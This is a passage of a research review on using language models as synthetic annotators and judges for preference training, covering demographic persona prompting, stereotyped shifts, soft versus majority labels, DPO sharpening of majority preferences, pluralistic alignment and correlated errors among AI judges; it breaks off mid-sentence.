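Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, trained only to continue text, and twelve were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests. The human data consisted of 43,402 ratings by 971 annotators, who judged how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were. For each text, the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to the five answer options with the ratings from each group.

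Even without a profile in the prompt, the judges were closest to White and college-educated annotators. The average gap between their similarity to White annotators and their similarity to Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving more than a third of the answers by one step on a five-point scale. The models matched men and women equally well. Most base models were closest to the oldest annotators, and most instruction-tuned models to the youngest.

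A developer who leaves out the persona therefore doesn't get an average annotator. Mixing models from different companies may not produce one either. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of legal judgements about what is reasonable, found that the model families leaned towards broadly the same demographic groups. It also found that strong alignment with a group on any single question was rare, so a developer would have to look across many questions to notice the pattern.

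### What a demographic profile changes

Occhipinti and colleagues then added profiles with one or two attributes, such as "woman" or "Black woman", and measured whether this brought the judge closer to that group's ratings. Ten of the 11 base models improved. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse.

The average effect for the instruction-tuned models was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Profiles brought these judges closer to White annotators and to men, and moved them away from Asian annotators, women and Black annotators. The loss was largest for Black annotators, at 0.033 across the three tasks and 0.074 on offensiveness, which is like moving 30% of the answers one step in the wrong direction. The loss on offensiveness was 0.087 for Black women. Politeness ratings showed no such harm to minority groups.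 Larger models matched annotators better overall, but gained no more from the profiles than small ones.

To find out why, the researchers compared each group's real difference from the average annotator with the shift its profile caused in the judge's ratings. The table gives some of these figures, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The columns would match if profiles worked perfectly and the judge started from the average annotator's view.

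| Task and group | Real difference | Shift in base models | Shift in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, men | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.047 | +0.029 |
| Politeness, White | −0.001 | +0.054 | +0.051 |

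Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the profile made the instruction-tuned judges exaggerate the difference by about half. Women rated the comments almost exactly as the average annotator did, yet their profile still raised the judges' ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile activates a stereotype that such a person takes offence more easily.

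Part of the shift, though, seems to come from adding any profile at all, and subtracting one group's shift from another's removes this part. On offensiveness, the real gap between Black and White annotators was 0.070. The instruction-tuned judges produced a gap of 0.106, while the base models were close to the real gap at 0.075. The instruction-tuned judges also rated comments 0.043 higher as women than as men, although real women rated them very slightly lower than real men did. On politeness, the instruction-tuned judges' gap between Asian and White annotators was −0.022, close to the real −0.026. The stereotype explanation therefore fits the gender and race results on offensiveness well, but the politeness result looks more like a correct group difference plus a general upward shift.

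That general shift can also make a profile look useful when it isn't. The judges initially rated emails much less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58), so almost anything that raised their ratings improved the match. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the judge in the direction the group actually differed. A developer should therefore check whether the judge reproduces the differences between groups, as well as how closely it matches each group's ratings.

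The study covers three English-language tasks and no model above 70 billion parameters. Each text had only about six ratings before the researchers split them by group. The study also used ratings, whereas preference data records which of two responses a judge prefers. A shift that raises every rating equally would not affect that preference, but an exaggerated reaction to one kind of content would if only one response contained it.

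### Adding more attributes

If a short profile misleads the judge, a fuller one might correct it. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested this with every combination of the available attributes on five tasks, using five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They measured agreement using a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

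Agreement usually peaked when the prompt included one to three attributes and fell when it included all of them. On toxicity, Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 with no profile to 0.323 with sexual and gender identity plus political affiliation, and no model did best with all eight attributes. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile. When the prompt included the annotator's race, kappa fell by about 0.10 for Llama, to 0.252, and by about 0.14 for DeepSeek, to 0.101.

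The peak at two attributes arises partly because the study reports the best combination for each number of attributes. Eight attributes form 28 pairs but only one full set, so the pairs have more chances to do well by luck. Luck can't be the whole explanation, because there are 70 combinations of four attributes and those should then have done best. But a developer who picks the best pair from such a search should confirm the result on new data.

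Profiles tended to help the model when the subgroups within an attribute, such as liberals and conservatives, responded to the same words in the same direction. How strongly the attribute influenced the human ratings did not predict whether it helped. This is discouraging for anyone building group-specific data, because a separate judge for each group is most useful where the groups respond in opposite ways.

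Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, ran a simpler test. Four open models rated texts and conversations as demographic personas, and the researchers compared their errors with those of a rule that always predicts the dataset's average rating. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 was more accurate than this rule on offensiveness, toxicity and safety, but less accurate on politeness and on how well doctors communicate with patients. The other three models were more accurate than the rule in only one of 15 comparisons. In general, errors were no larger for minority groups than for majority groups. This is consistent with the losses for Black annotators, because a judge can be equally inaccurate for every group and still move further from one group's ratings when told to represent that group.

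The researchers added synthetic ratings from the Llama model to the training data of a model that predicts individual annotators' ratings. This improved its predictions on offensiveness and safety, where annotators disagreed a lot, but not on doctors' communication, where ratings depend on personal experience of medical care. Randomly chosen personas helped more than personas selected for their variety of views.

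### Predicting one person's choice

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) reports an early test using real choices between chatbot responses. GPT-4 read a PRISM participant's profile and predicted which of two responses that person had preferred. It was right 73% of the time. On OpinionQA's survey questions it was right 63% of the time, about the same as the majority vote of three people who read the same profiles.

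The researchers suspected that profiles often lack the relevant information, as when one has to guess a doctor's favourite drink knowing only her profession. They therefore asked each model to state its certainty from 1 to 100. When GPT-4 reported high certainty, using a threshold of 80, it was right on 90% of PRISM choices and 80% of OpinionQA answers. But it reported high certainty in only 12% of PRISM cases and 16% of OpinionQA cases, and GPT-3.5's stated certainty did not predict its accuracy.

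Filtering by certainty gives cleaner labels, but probably less representative ones. It keeps the cases where a profile clearly favours one label and drops those where members of a group are hard to predict. High confidence can also be misplaced. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that when models chose a label that no human annotator had given, the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were more confident than those with 1 or 1.5 billion.

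Dong and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was just as accurate on PRISM when the profile contained only the least informative attribute. This casts doubt on the 73% figure, because GPT-4 was apparently predicting which response people in general would like. The result fits Ryan and colleagues' finding that demographics did not help on PRISM choices where AI judges disagreed.

Accuracy on individual choices is also a poor target for a developer who wants to represent a group. If 70% of nurses prefer A, a synthetic annotator that always chooses A will match a randomly chosen nurse 70% of the time. An annotator that reproduces the group's split exactly, by choosing A 70% of the time, will match only 58% of the time.

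*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger comparison. It brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had each talk with four models and rank them. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using their profile from the original study. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the four models in much the same order as the real ones, but their individual judgements were far less consistent than people's own. The simulated judgements also depended heavily on the order in which the models were shown. When GPT-4o only had to judge, the model shown first came top in 33.8% of rankings and the one shown last in 15.0%. For people, the share ranged from 23.2% to 28.6% across the four positions. Longer and more flattering answers appealed to real and simulated participants about equally.

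Models more recent than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, can do fairly well with good information about a person. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), GPT-5.4 chose on behalf of individuals using prompts that a model had written about their preferences. It matched their own choices 71% of the time with prompts written by GPT and 74% with prompts written by Claude. When people's stated preferences conflicted with their earlier choices, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the stated preferences.

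None of these studies tests whether an AI judge from 2026 reproduces how each demographic group splits between two responses. Human data suitable for such a test is becoming available. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports evaluations of 28 models by 23,404 British and American participants, recruited in 22 groups by location, age, ethnicity and politics.

### Flattened groups, exaggerated differences

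Models can also portray the members of a group as too similar. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, call this flattening and distinguish it from misportraying a group's views. They found both problems in four models, using studies with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They also warn that prompting with an identity treats it as determining what a person thinks.

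Newer models still understate how much people within a group disagree. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, with extended reasoning switched off. It had 640 Korean personas choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. The share of personas choosing a position differed from the share in a national survey by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. On a question about work and family, every GPT-6-sol persona chose the same position, which 61% of people in the survey had chosen.

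In a version that used the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people who shared those attributes. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, GPT-6-sol matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with ten ties. Demographic attributes reduced the average error from 41 points to 30, but adding a life story to each persona did not reduce it further. The personas came from the Nemotron collection, which Song and Hong had found to match Korea's population register closely, so accurate demographics were not enough to produce accurate opinions.

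Flattening the variation within groups can exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose 60% of younger nurses and 45% of older ones prefer a short answer. If every persona gives its group's majority view, the shares become 100% and 0%, and the gap grows from 15 points to 100.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 economic questions from a Pew survey to compare three open base models with versions that had been through instruction tuning and similar training. When the models answered interview questions as members of a group, the trained versions made the differences between groups about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%. The average distance from the real answers was 0.44 for the base models and 0.64 for the trained versions, which was worse than the 0.58 from spreading answers evenly over all options.

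Raising the temperature did not restore the missing variety, and a stronger model's answers may vary even less. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same likelihood rating every time across 30 samples of a question. In the same study's tests of other models, varying the persona produced less variation than there is among people. Some kinds of people may be missing altogether. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) describes a bias in simulated respondents that would make a synthetic population nicer than the real one.

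### Estimating a group instead of imitating its members

The same trained models did better when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked them directly what percentage of a group would give each answer. Their average distance fell from 0.64 to 0.46, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.27. A model can evidently give a useful estimate of how a group divides without being able to reproduce that division by simulating one member at a time.

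*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for using models to estimate a group's judgements. It argues that human annotators who are asked what a group thinks are also only estimating, and that models often estimate better. The main test used 120 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 members of the group it targeted. Other people and several models then estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single estimate from a person, even if that person belonged to the group.

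A model's estimate of a group's judgement can be more accurate than one real member's answer, by the reasoning Bang and colleagues used to compare models with polls. If 70% of a group finds a comment toxic, one member's answer has an average squared error of 0.21 as an estimate of that share, and the average of *k* members' answers has an error of 0.21/*k*. If the developer can afford only one label, a model with an average squared error below 0.21 is the better choice. Amin and colleagues found that one model estimate of women's judgements was about as accurate as three to five direct answers.

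That is an advantage for a developer with almost no human data, but it is not a high standard. By the same arithmetic, an estimate as accurate as one based on three to five answers is typically off by 20 to 26 percentage points, only slightly better than the 23 to 31 points that Jang and colleagues found and treated as a failure. The two studies found similar accuracy, but one compared the models with a handful of annotators and the other with a national survey. On American polls, Bang and colleagues estimated that the strongest current model was as informative as 27 members of a subgroup, which would correspond to a typical error of about 9 points.

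The advantage also depends on the group. On a second dataset, with over 100 safety judgements for each conversation, Amin and colleagues found that the model's error grew as the group became more specific or less common. People were also better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Extended reasoning could make the estimates worse, because a model would start applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting how many people would object.

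Amin and colleagues describe their target as a group's average, not its full distribution. This doesn't matter for a single preference pair, because the share who choose A is the whole distribution. A developer could ask what percentage of care-home nurses would prefer response A and use the answer as a soft label. Such estimates don't show which nurses prefer A, or whether those who prefer short answers also prefer a formal tone. They are also least reliable for specific groups such as care-home nurses.

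### Stable runs, different models

A judge that gives consistent answers when a request is repeated can look more trustworthy than it is. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely travellers of various ages and education levels were to fly to each of 300 American airports. Each model's top five destinations settled after a few runs, and most later variation was among unlikely destinations. However, different models agreed little with one another. Llama models of different sizes named the same top five in fewer than 13% of cases.

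The researchers measured these differences with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Switching between Llama models of different sizes changed the predicted preferences more (0.36 to 0.50) than changing the traveller or the setting in the prompt did (0.13 to 0.33). The same pattern appeared for restaurants and consumer products, and was weaker in the Qwen and Mistral families. Models have far more room to disagree over 300 options than over two responses, and the study did not include real travellers, so it can't show which model was closest to them. It does show that a stable answer may be specific to one model.

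The choice of judge also affects verdicts on response pairs. Awuni and colleagues calculated that changing the mix of model families on a panel altered 18.5% of its verdicts, compared with a panel balanced across families. Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are accurate either. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compared eight judges' choices with people's choices between chatbot responses that contained advertising. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K3 agreed with one another more than with the other three judges. But the majority vote of all eight predicted people's choices less accurately than Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained with DPO on human preferences.

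## Does training on representative data produce a representative model?

Even if synthetic annotators judged every response pair exactly as the target population would, a model trained on their labels could still answer almost entirely as the majority prefers. Preference training moves the model toward high-scoring responses, and when annotators disagree, the response most of them prefer gets the higher score. Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants the model to do when its users disagree.

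### Three kinds of representative model

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism a model could aim for. Distributional pluralism means the model gives each answer as often as the population would. Steerable pluralism means it adapts its answers to a stated perspective, such as a profession, a culture or a set of values. Overton pluralism means it presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable at a given time.

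| Aim | Data it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the population's proportions | The share of people behind each answer | Harmful opinions appear in proportion too |
| Adapt to a user or group | Judgements linked to whoever made them | Broad groups invite stereotypes |
| Present the range of views | A list of reasonable answers to each prompt | A list that is too long creates false balance |

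A preference label records which response won, not whether the loser was acceptable, so preference pairs alone don't show which answers are reasonable. To find out, Sorensen and colleagues suggest asking a sample of people for their own answers, grouping the similar ones, and then polling people on which are reasonable. The developer keeps the answers with enough support and trains the model to combine them in one reply.

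Synthetic annotators can supply the data for the first two aims together if the developer saves each label with its persona. The developer can then pool the labels to find what share of the population holds each preference, or separate them by group to find each group's preferences. A developer who saves only the pooled shares can no longer adapt the model to a group.

The right aim varies with the request. A nurse who asks for a summary needs a model that adapts, but if she asks whether to report a friend's mistake, hearing several views may serve her better. Proportional answers are mainly useful for simulating a population, for example to test a survey before paying to run it. Sorensen and colleagues note that the randomness of these answers is unwelcome when a developer needs tight control over a model's behaviour.

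*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that ordinary training already helps models present several views, because long replies usually mention a few. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several views deliberately. An earlier method needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers.

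### How training removes a minority

In the earlier example, 62% of annotators preferred a short answer, and a model trained with β at 0.1 gave it 99% of the time. Because the Bradley-Terry score gap for a preference share *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the same calculation for any share gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

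With β at 0.1, training raises the population's odds to the tenth power. The table shows how often the best possible model gives one response rather than an alternative, if the reference model gives both equally often.

| Share who prefer the response | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 41% | 33% | 14% | 3% |
| 62% | 62% | 73% | 92% | 99% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

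Correcting the mix of annotators could raise the share from 41% to 62%, as in that example, and so move the model from giving short answers 3% of the time to 99% of the time. Nearly all its answers would then suit the other group, instead of being divided between the two.

Setting β to 1 reproduces the population's shares only if the reference model is evenly balanced. If the reference model writes the short answer 30% of the time, the trained model will write it 41% of the time instead of the population's 62%. A β of 1 also preserves mistakes. If 5% of annotators carelessly pick a wrong answer, the model keeps giving it in 5% of replies, whereas a β of 0.1 removes it. Because the objective has only one β, sharpening the distribution to remove such errors also suppresses real minority preferences.

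These figures describe the end point of unlimited training. Real training stops earlier, so a real model may move less far towards the majority.

### Keeping the split in the labels

A developer with several votes on each pair can train on every vote, turn the votes into a soft label, or keep only the majority's choice. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, give the Bradley-Terry loss for a soft label *t* and a score gap *d*:

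$$\ell(d,t) = -t \log \sigma(d) - (1-t)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

This loss equals the average loss from training on each vote separately, so the two choices are equivalent. The loss is lowest at the gap that matches the split, again 0.49 for a 62% share. A majority label sets *t* to 1 for both a 62:38 split and a unanimous vote.

Majority labels exaggerate people's preferences more when each pair has more annotators. Suppose a dataset has many pairs of a short and a long answer, and in each pair, 62% of people prefer the short one. With five annotators per pair, the majority picks the short answer on about 72% of the pairs. With 25 annotators, it does so on about 89%. A reward model trained on these labels will learn a much stronger preference for short answers than people have.

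Majority labels are still common, according to Halpern and colleagues. In the four datasets they used, the majority averaged between 63% and 84% of the votes, so keeping only the majority's choice would discard 16% to 37% of the judgements.

Most preference datasets have only one human vote per pair, which leaves no split to preserve. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimate the missing disagreement with synthetic judgements. They had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary, and converted the votes into a margin:

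$$m = \frac{|v - n/2|}{n/2}$$

Here *v* is the number of votes for one response and *n* is the total. A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote gives 0.6, and an even split gives 0. The human label still determines which response wins, but the loss subtracts the margin from the score gap. If the gap is currently 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is almost twice as large for a unanimous pair as for an evenly split one.

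For 150 test pairs, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The researchers measured the correlation between a reward model's predictions and these estimates, where 1 is perfect.

| Test pairs | Without margin | With margin |
|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers (106) | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| One correct answer (44) | 0.802 | 0.799 |
| PRISM (25) | 0.472 | 0.658 |
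| WebGPT (25) | 0.677 | 0.637 |

The gain appeared on questions with more than one good answer, as it should. But the test is small, and three people's guesses about ten others are a weak substitute for a population. The model without a margin was also a public one that others had trained, while Padmakumar and colleagues trained theirs with a search for the best learning rate, so some of the gain could come from that search.

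The ten votes measure how undecided one model is, which may have little to do with how much people disagree. A developer could replace the ten repeated runs with ten personas drawn from the target population. It would then make more sense to use the votes as a soft label, because a soft label stops pushing the two scores apart once their gap matches the split. The ordinary loss keeps pushing them apart, even with a margin of 0.

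Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, so it won't show whether soft labels carry the right information. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on about 100,000 pairs with soft labels from a statistical model. They then shuffled the strengths of preference among pairs in the same part of the data, without changing which response won. With or without shuffling, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of that of a model trained on hard labels. The average score gap was 90% of the hard-label model's gap with the original strengths and 82% with the shuffled ones. A developer who wants a model to reflect disagreement should therefore compare its predicted shares with real ones.

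### What ratings from real people did to seven models

Ali and colleagues tested several of these choices on the ratings they collected from Americans and Germans. They used DPO to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, then had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average drop in toxicity across the models for different ways of handling disagreement between raters.

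| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average them | 0.229 |
| Take the majority | 0.158 |
| Pick one rater at random | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority. Some of this difference may come from having more data. The 1,761 rated responses had 5,475 toxicity ratings, and raters disagreed about some 85% of the responses, so requiring a unanimous rating left only about 260. But averaging did much better than majority voting, even though both leave one rating per response. This is the study's best evidence that the minority's ratings contain useful information.

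The rating scale mattered less. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a two-point scale. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging points on the five-point one. The two-point version also had less data because it dropped all neutral ratings.

Training on different groups' ratings had smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, which GPT-4o-mini scored as 0 or 1, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. In each comparison, the two groups' models did not differ significantly on the quality they had not been trained on.

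The last comparison shows why such scores need careful interpretation. Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants had, with 44% higher odds of giving a higher rating. These more generous ratings may have left less to correct in training, or GPT-4o-mini may rate emotional awareness more as the White participants did. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because a single AI judge scored every model by the same standard. It does show that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour. The researchers would have to ask a group's members to learn whether a model trained on their ratings suits them better.

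Reducing toxicity is also a different goal from representing a group. If the group doesn't mind coarse jokes, a model that represents it should make some, but this study would count them as failures.

Ali and colleagues also found that training on two qualities at once reduced toxicity less than training on toxicity alone. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.243 when trained on toxicity alone and by 0.159 when trained on both. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt, reduced it by only 0.020 when trained on both.

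### Separate models that remain too similar

Training one model per group seems to avoid the conflict between groups, but the models can still lose most of the differences between them. Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a model for each of five countries on preference pairs built from survey answers. For every two countries, they averaged the gap between their real scores on the nine cultural dimensions of the GLOBE study, then did the same for the trained models. The average gap was 0.494 points for the countries and 0.089 for the models, so the training preserved about 18% of the variation.

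Repeating the training with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate the preferred responses and ignores the rejected ones, preserved 23% of the variation after one pass through the data and 30% after two. DPO preserved 18% after its single pass, so the fair comparison is with 23%. The further rise to 30% came from longer training, which suggests that the models had not yet learned all they could from the data.

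Sharpening could also explain part of the loss, because it can shrink the difference between two countries when their majorities agree, although it exaggerates the difference when they disagree. Suppose 55% of people in one country and 90% in another prefer the same response. With β at 0.1, the value used here, the best possible models for the two countries would give that response 88% and almost 100% of the time, respectively, which reduces the difference from 35 percentage points to 12.

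The 18% figure is uncertain because the countries' scores come from a questionnaire and the models' from an AI judge, which may use less of the scale. A wider spread also would not guarantee accuracy, since models can differ from one another in the wrong ways.

The result also depends on the starting model. Training on the same Brazilian data reduced the distance from the real scores by 6.7% and 6.0% for two Qwen models, whereas training Llama reduced it by at least 15.7% for every country, though the researchers had not adjusted the training settings for Qwen. They also suggest that earlier safety training may limit some changes, which would explain why scores on gender equality barely moved. A developer may welcome that limit when a country's respondents favour unequal rights to jobs.

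### Imitating the range of human answers

In theory, supervised fine-tuning has an advantage when the goal is proportional answers. Its loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, and it has no β that raises the odds to a higher power. If 62% of the example answers are short, the ideal model writes short answers 62% of the time.

*PolyAlign* (Sai Teja, Khan et al., 2026) builds on this idea by sorting human-written responses into buckets by language, type of conversation, kind of response and length, and trying to match the normal range of human writing in each. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning in which every bucket has the same total weight, which is post-stratification with equal target shares. If one bucket has 9,000 examples and another has 1,000, each example gets a weight of about 0.56 in the first and 5 in the second.

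The second stage adds a penalty to DPO. For each bucket, the researchers record the range of each linguistic feature that covers the middle 80% of human responses. A separate model, the critic, is trained to estimate how far a response falls outside these ranges. The penalty grows when the language model favours responses far outside them.

*PolyAlign* tested four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters in English and Chinese. One of its two stages had the best overall score in seven of the eight combinations of model and language. The exception was Gemma-2-2B in Chinese, where ordinary supervised fine-tuning scored 0.489 and the better stage scored 0.245. The overall score includes a measure based on the same feature ranges that *PolyAlign* uses, which gives it an advantage over methods that don't use them.

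A separate measure scores how closely the distribution of a model's responses matches that of human responses, with 1 as the best score. Ordinary DPO scored lower than ordinary supervised fine-tuning in all eight cases, and adding the second stage of *PolyAlign* lowered the score every time. For Qwen2.5-3B in English, the scores were 0.918 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.757 for DPO, 0.903 after the first stage of *PolyAlign* and 0.779 after the second. These results are consistent with those for the five countries' models. Preference training seems to narrow a model's answers even when its objective includes a term meant to prevent that.

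The buckets in *PolyAlign* describe situations rather than people, so the paper does not yet cover user groups such as nurses or pensioners. A developer could define buckets by user group and weight them by each group's share of the target population instead of equally. This would take answers written by members of each group, and Sai Teja and colleagues require at least 20 human responses per bucket.

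### Several reward models that disagree as people do

Halpern and colleagues keep preference training but replace the single reward model with a small set of them. Each reward model $r_j$ has a weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights add up to one. The share of the set that prefers response *a* to response *b* is

$$\hat p = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(a) > r_j(b)\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if reward model *j* scores *a* higher and 0 if not. The set is pairwise calibrated if this share matches the annotators' share on every pair. For the short and long answers, two reward models with weights of 0.62 and 0.38 would do, one favouring each answer.

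The developer then trains a separate language model on each reward model. Sharpening still happens within each language model, so one nearly always gives the short answer and the other nearly always gives the long answer. The mixture weights assigned to the two models preserve the 62:38 split.

A few reward models can be enough, however large the population is. If we draw *k* annotators at random and build a reward model that reproduces each person's choices, the models' vote is equivalent to a poll of *k* people. On a pair where the true share is *p*, the squared error of that vote averages *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). With 25 reward models, this is at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. At least one set of 25 must do as well as this average.

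Halpern and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can always find a perfectly calibrated set of reward models, even for a single prompt with exactly known shares. In practice, they add reward models one at a time, fit each to the disagreement the earlier ones have not explained, and then recompute the weights.

Researchers trained up to eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B. Three datasets had human votes, and the fourth used the ten reward models from *PersonalLLM* as annotators. Sets of two to four models predicted how annotators' preferences split on new prompts better than any single reward model that always sides with one response, and the gains levelled off at around six models. Models in the same set also ranked new responses differently.

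That comparison is a weak test. When preferences on a pair split 62:38, always siding with the majority gives a squared error of 0.144. Two equally weighted reward models that disagree average to 50%, which gives an error of 0.014 without using any information about the split. A single reward model trained on soft labels could also predict 62%. The reason to prefer a set of reward models is that a minority's reward model can be used to train a separate language model for that minority.

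The developer can use the resulting language models for any of the three aims, by showing the user every model's answer, choosing the model that suits the user, or picking one at random according to the weights. Choosing for a user is the hardest, because the method doesn't use any record of who voted, so nothing ties a reward model to nurses or any other group. With labels from personas, the developer could check which groups each reward model agrees with.

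Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limit on how much this can worsen calibration. The limit is loose, and in one case it allows a typical error to grow from 10 to 35 percentage points. Removing models also needs care because the reward model of a small group with unusual tastes may look like an outlier.

Pairwise data doesn't determine people's first choices among three or more responses. A developer who wants to represent those choices has to ask annotators, human or synthetic, to rank several responses or pick the best one.

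## What are the risks of letting AI judgements replace human feedback?

A developer can now write the responses, simulate the users, label the pairs and score the trained model without consulting anyone in the target population. This saves a lot of money but leaves out the people most likely to notice a mistake. Even an accurate simulation has problems. Some of the preferences it reproduces are for things a developer would refuse to build, and people who are only simulated have no say in what happens.

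### When a model checks its own work

In PERSONA, Castricato and colleagues used GPT-4 to write both responses, play the personas and evaluate the results, so none of these steps would catch a mistake that GPT-4 makes consistently about a population. For example, if GPT-4 wrongly predicts that hospital nurses want reassurance before facts, it will add reassurance when it rewrites an answer for a nurse, choose that rewrite when it plays the nurse, and give high marks to a model that has learned to reassure.

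Castricato and colleagues chose this design because using one model keeps differences in ability out of the comparison, and because anyone can test a new training method against the same preferences that produced the data. PERSONA is therefore a reasonable test of whether a method can learn a given set of preferences, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone holds them.

The problem can also arise when several models generate the data. Agarwal and colleagues generated PLURAL with three models, but one of them, GPT-5 Mini, also scored the trained models. People in India, Brazil and Japan provided an independent check. In Malaysia and Zimbabwe, Prolific had too few participants, so the evidence that training worked there comes from the AI judge's scores.

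### When a second model helps

The obvious remedy is to have a different model do the checking. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this can achieve. Two models judge the same set of false claims. If the first wrongly accepts a share *a* of them and the second a share *b*, the share that both accept is

$$F = ab + \rho \sqrt{ab\,(1-a)(1-b)}$$

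where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Take error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are unrelated, F is 0.5%, so the weaker model exposes 90% of the stronger one's mistakes by disagreeing. With a correlation of 0.3, F is about 2.5% and the weaker model exposes only half of them. If it makes every mistake the stronger one makes, F is 5% and it exposes none. The formula also works for preference labels if we count a label as an error when the target group would have chosen the other response.

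Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five sets of true and false claims. After they corrected for a tendency to say yes, on average a pair of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. They also trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal state. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Two inaccurate models will accept many of the same false claims by chance alone, so the second model's accuracy matters at least as much as its family. A developer needs feedback from some nurses to measure how accurate an AI judge is for nurses.

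Some shared errors can be detected without human labels. If a model accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", one of those answers must be wrong, and if two models do so, they share an error. This kind of check caught only 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, because a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one never contradicts itself. The nearest equivalent for preference data is to show each pair in both orders. That would not flag GPT-4's imaginary nurse, who always wants reassurance, because her choice would be the same in either order.

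### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When a model graded others against its own answers, it overrated models weaker than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it counted shared mistakes as correct.

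Adding more judges helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of *k* judges is worth when the average correlation between their errors is ρ:

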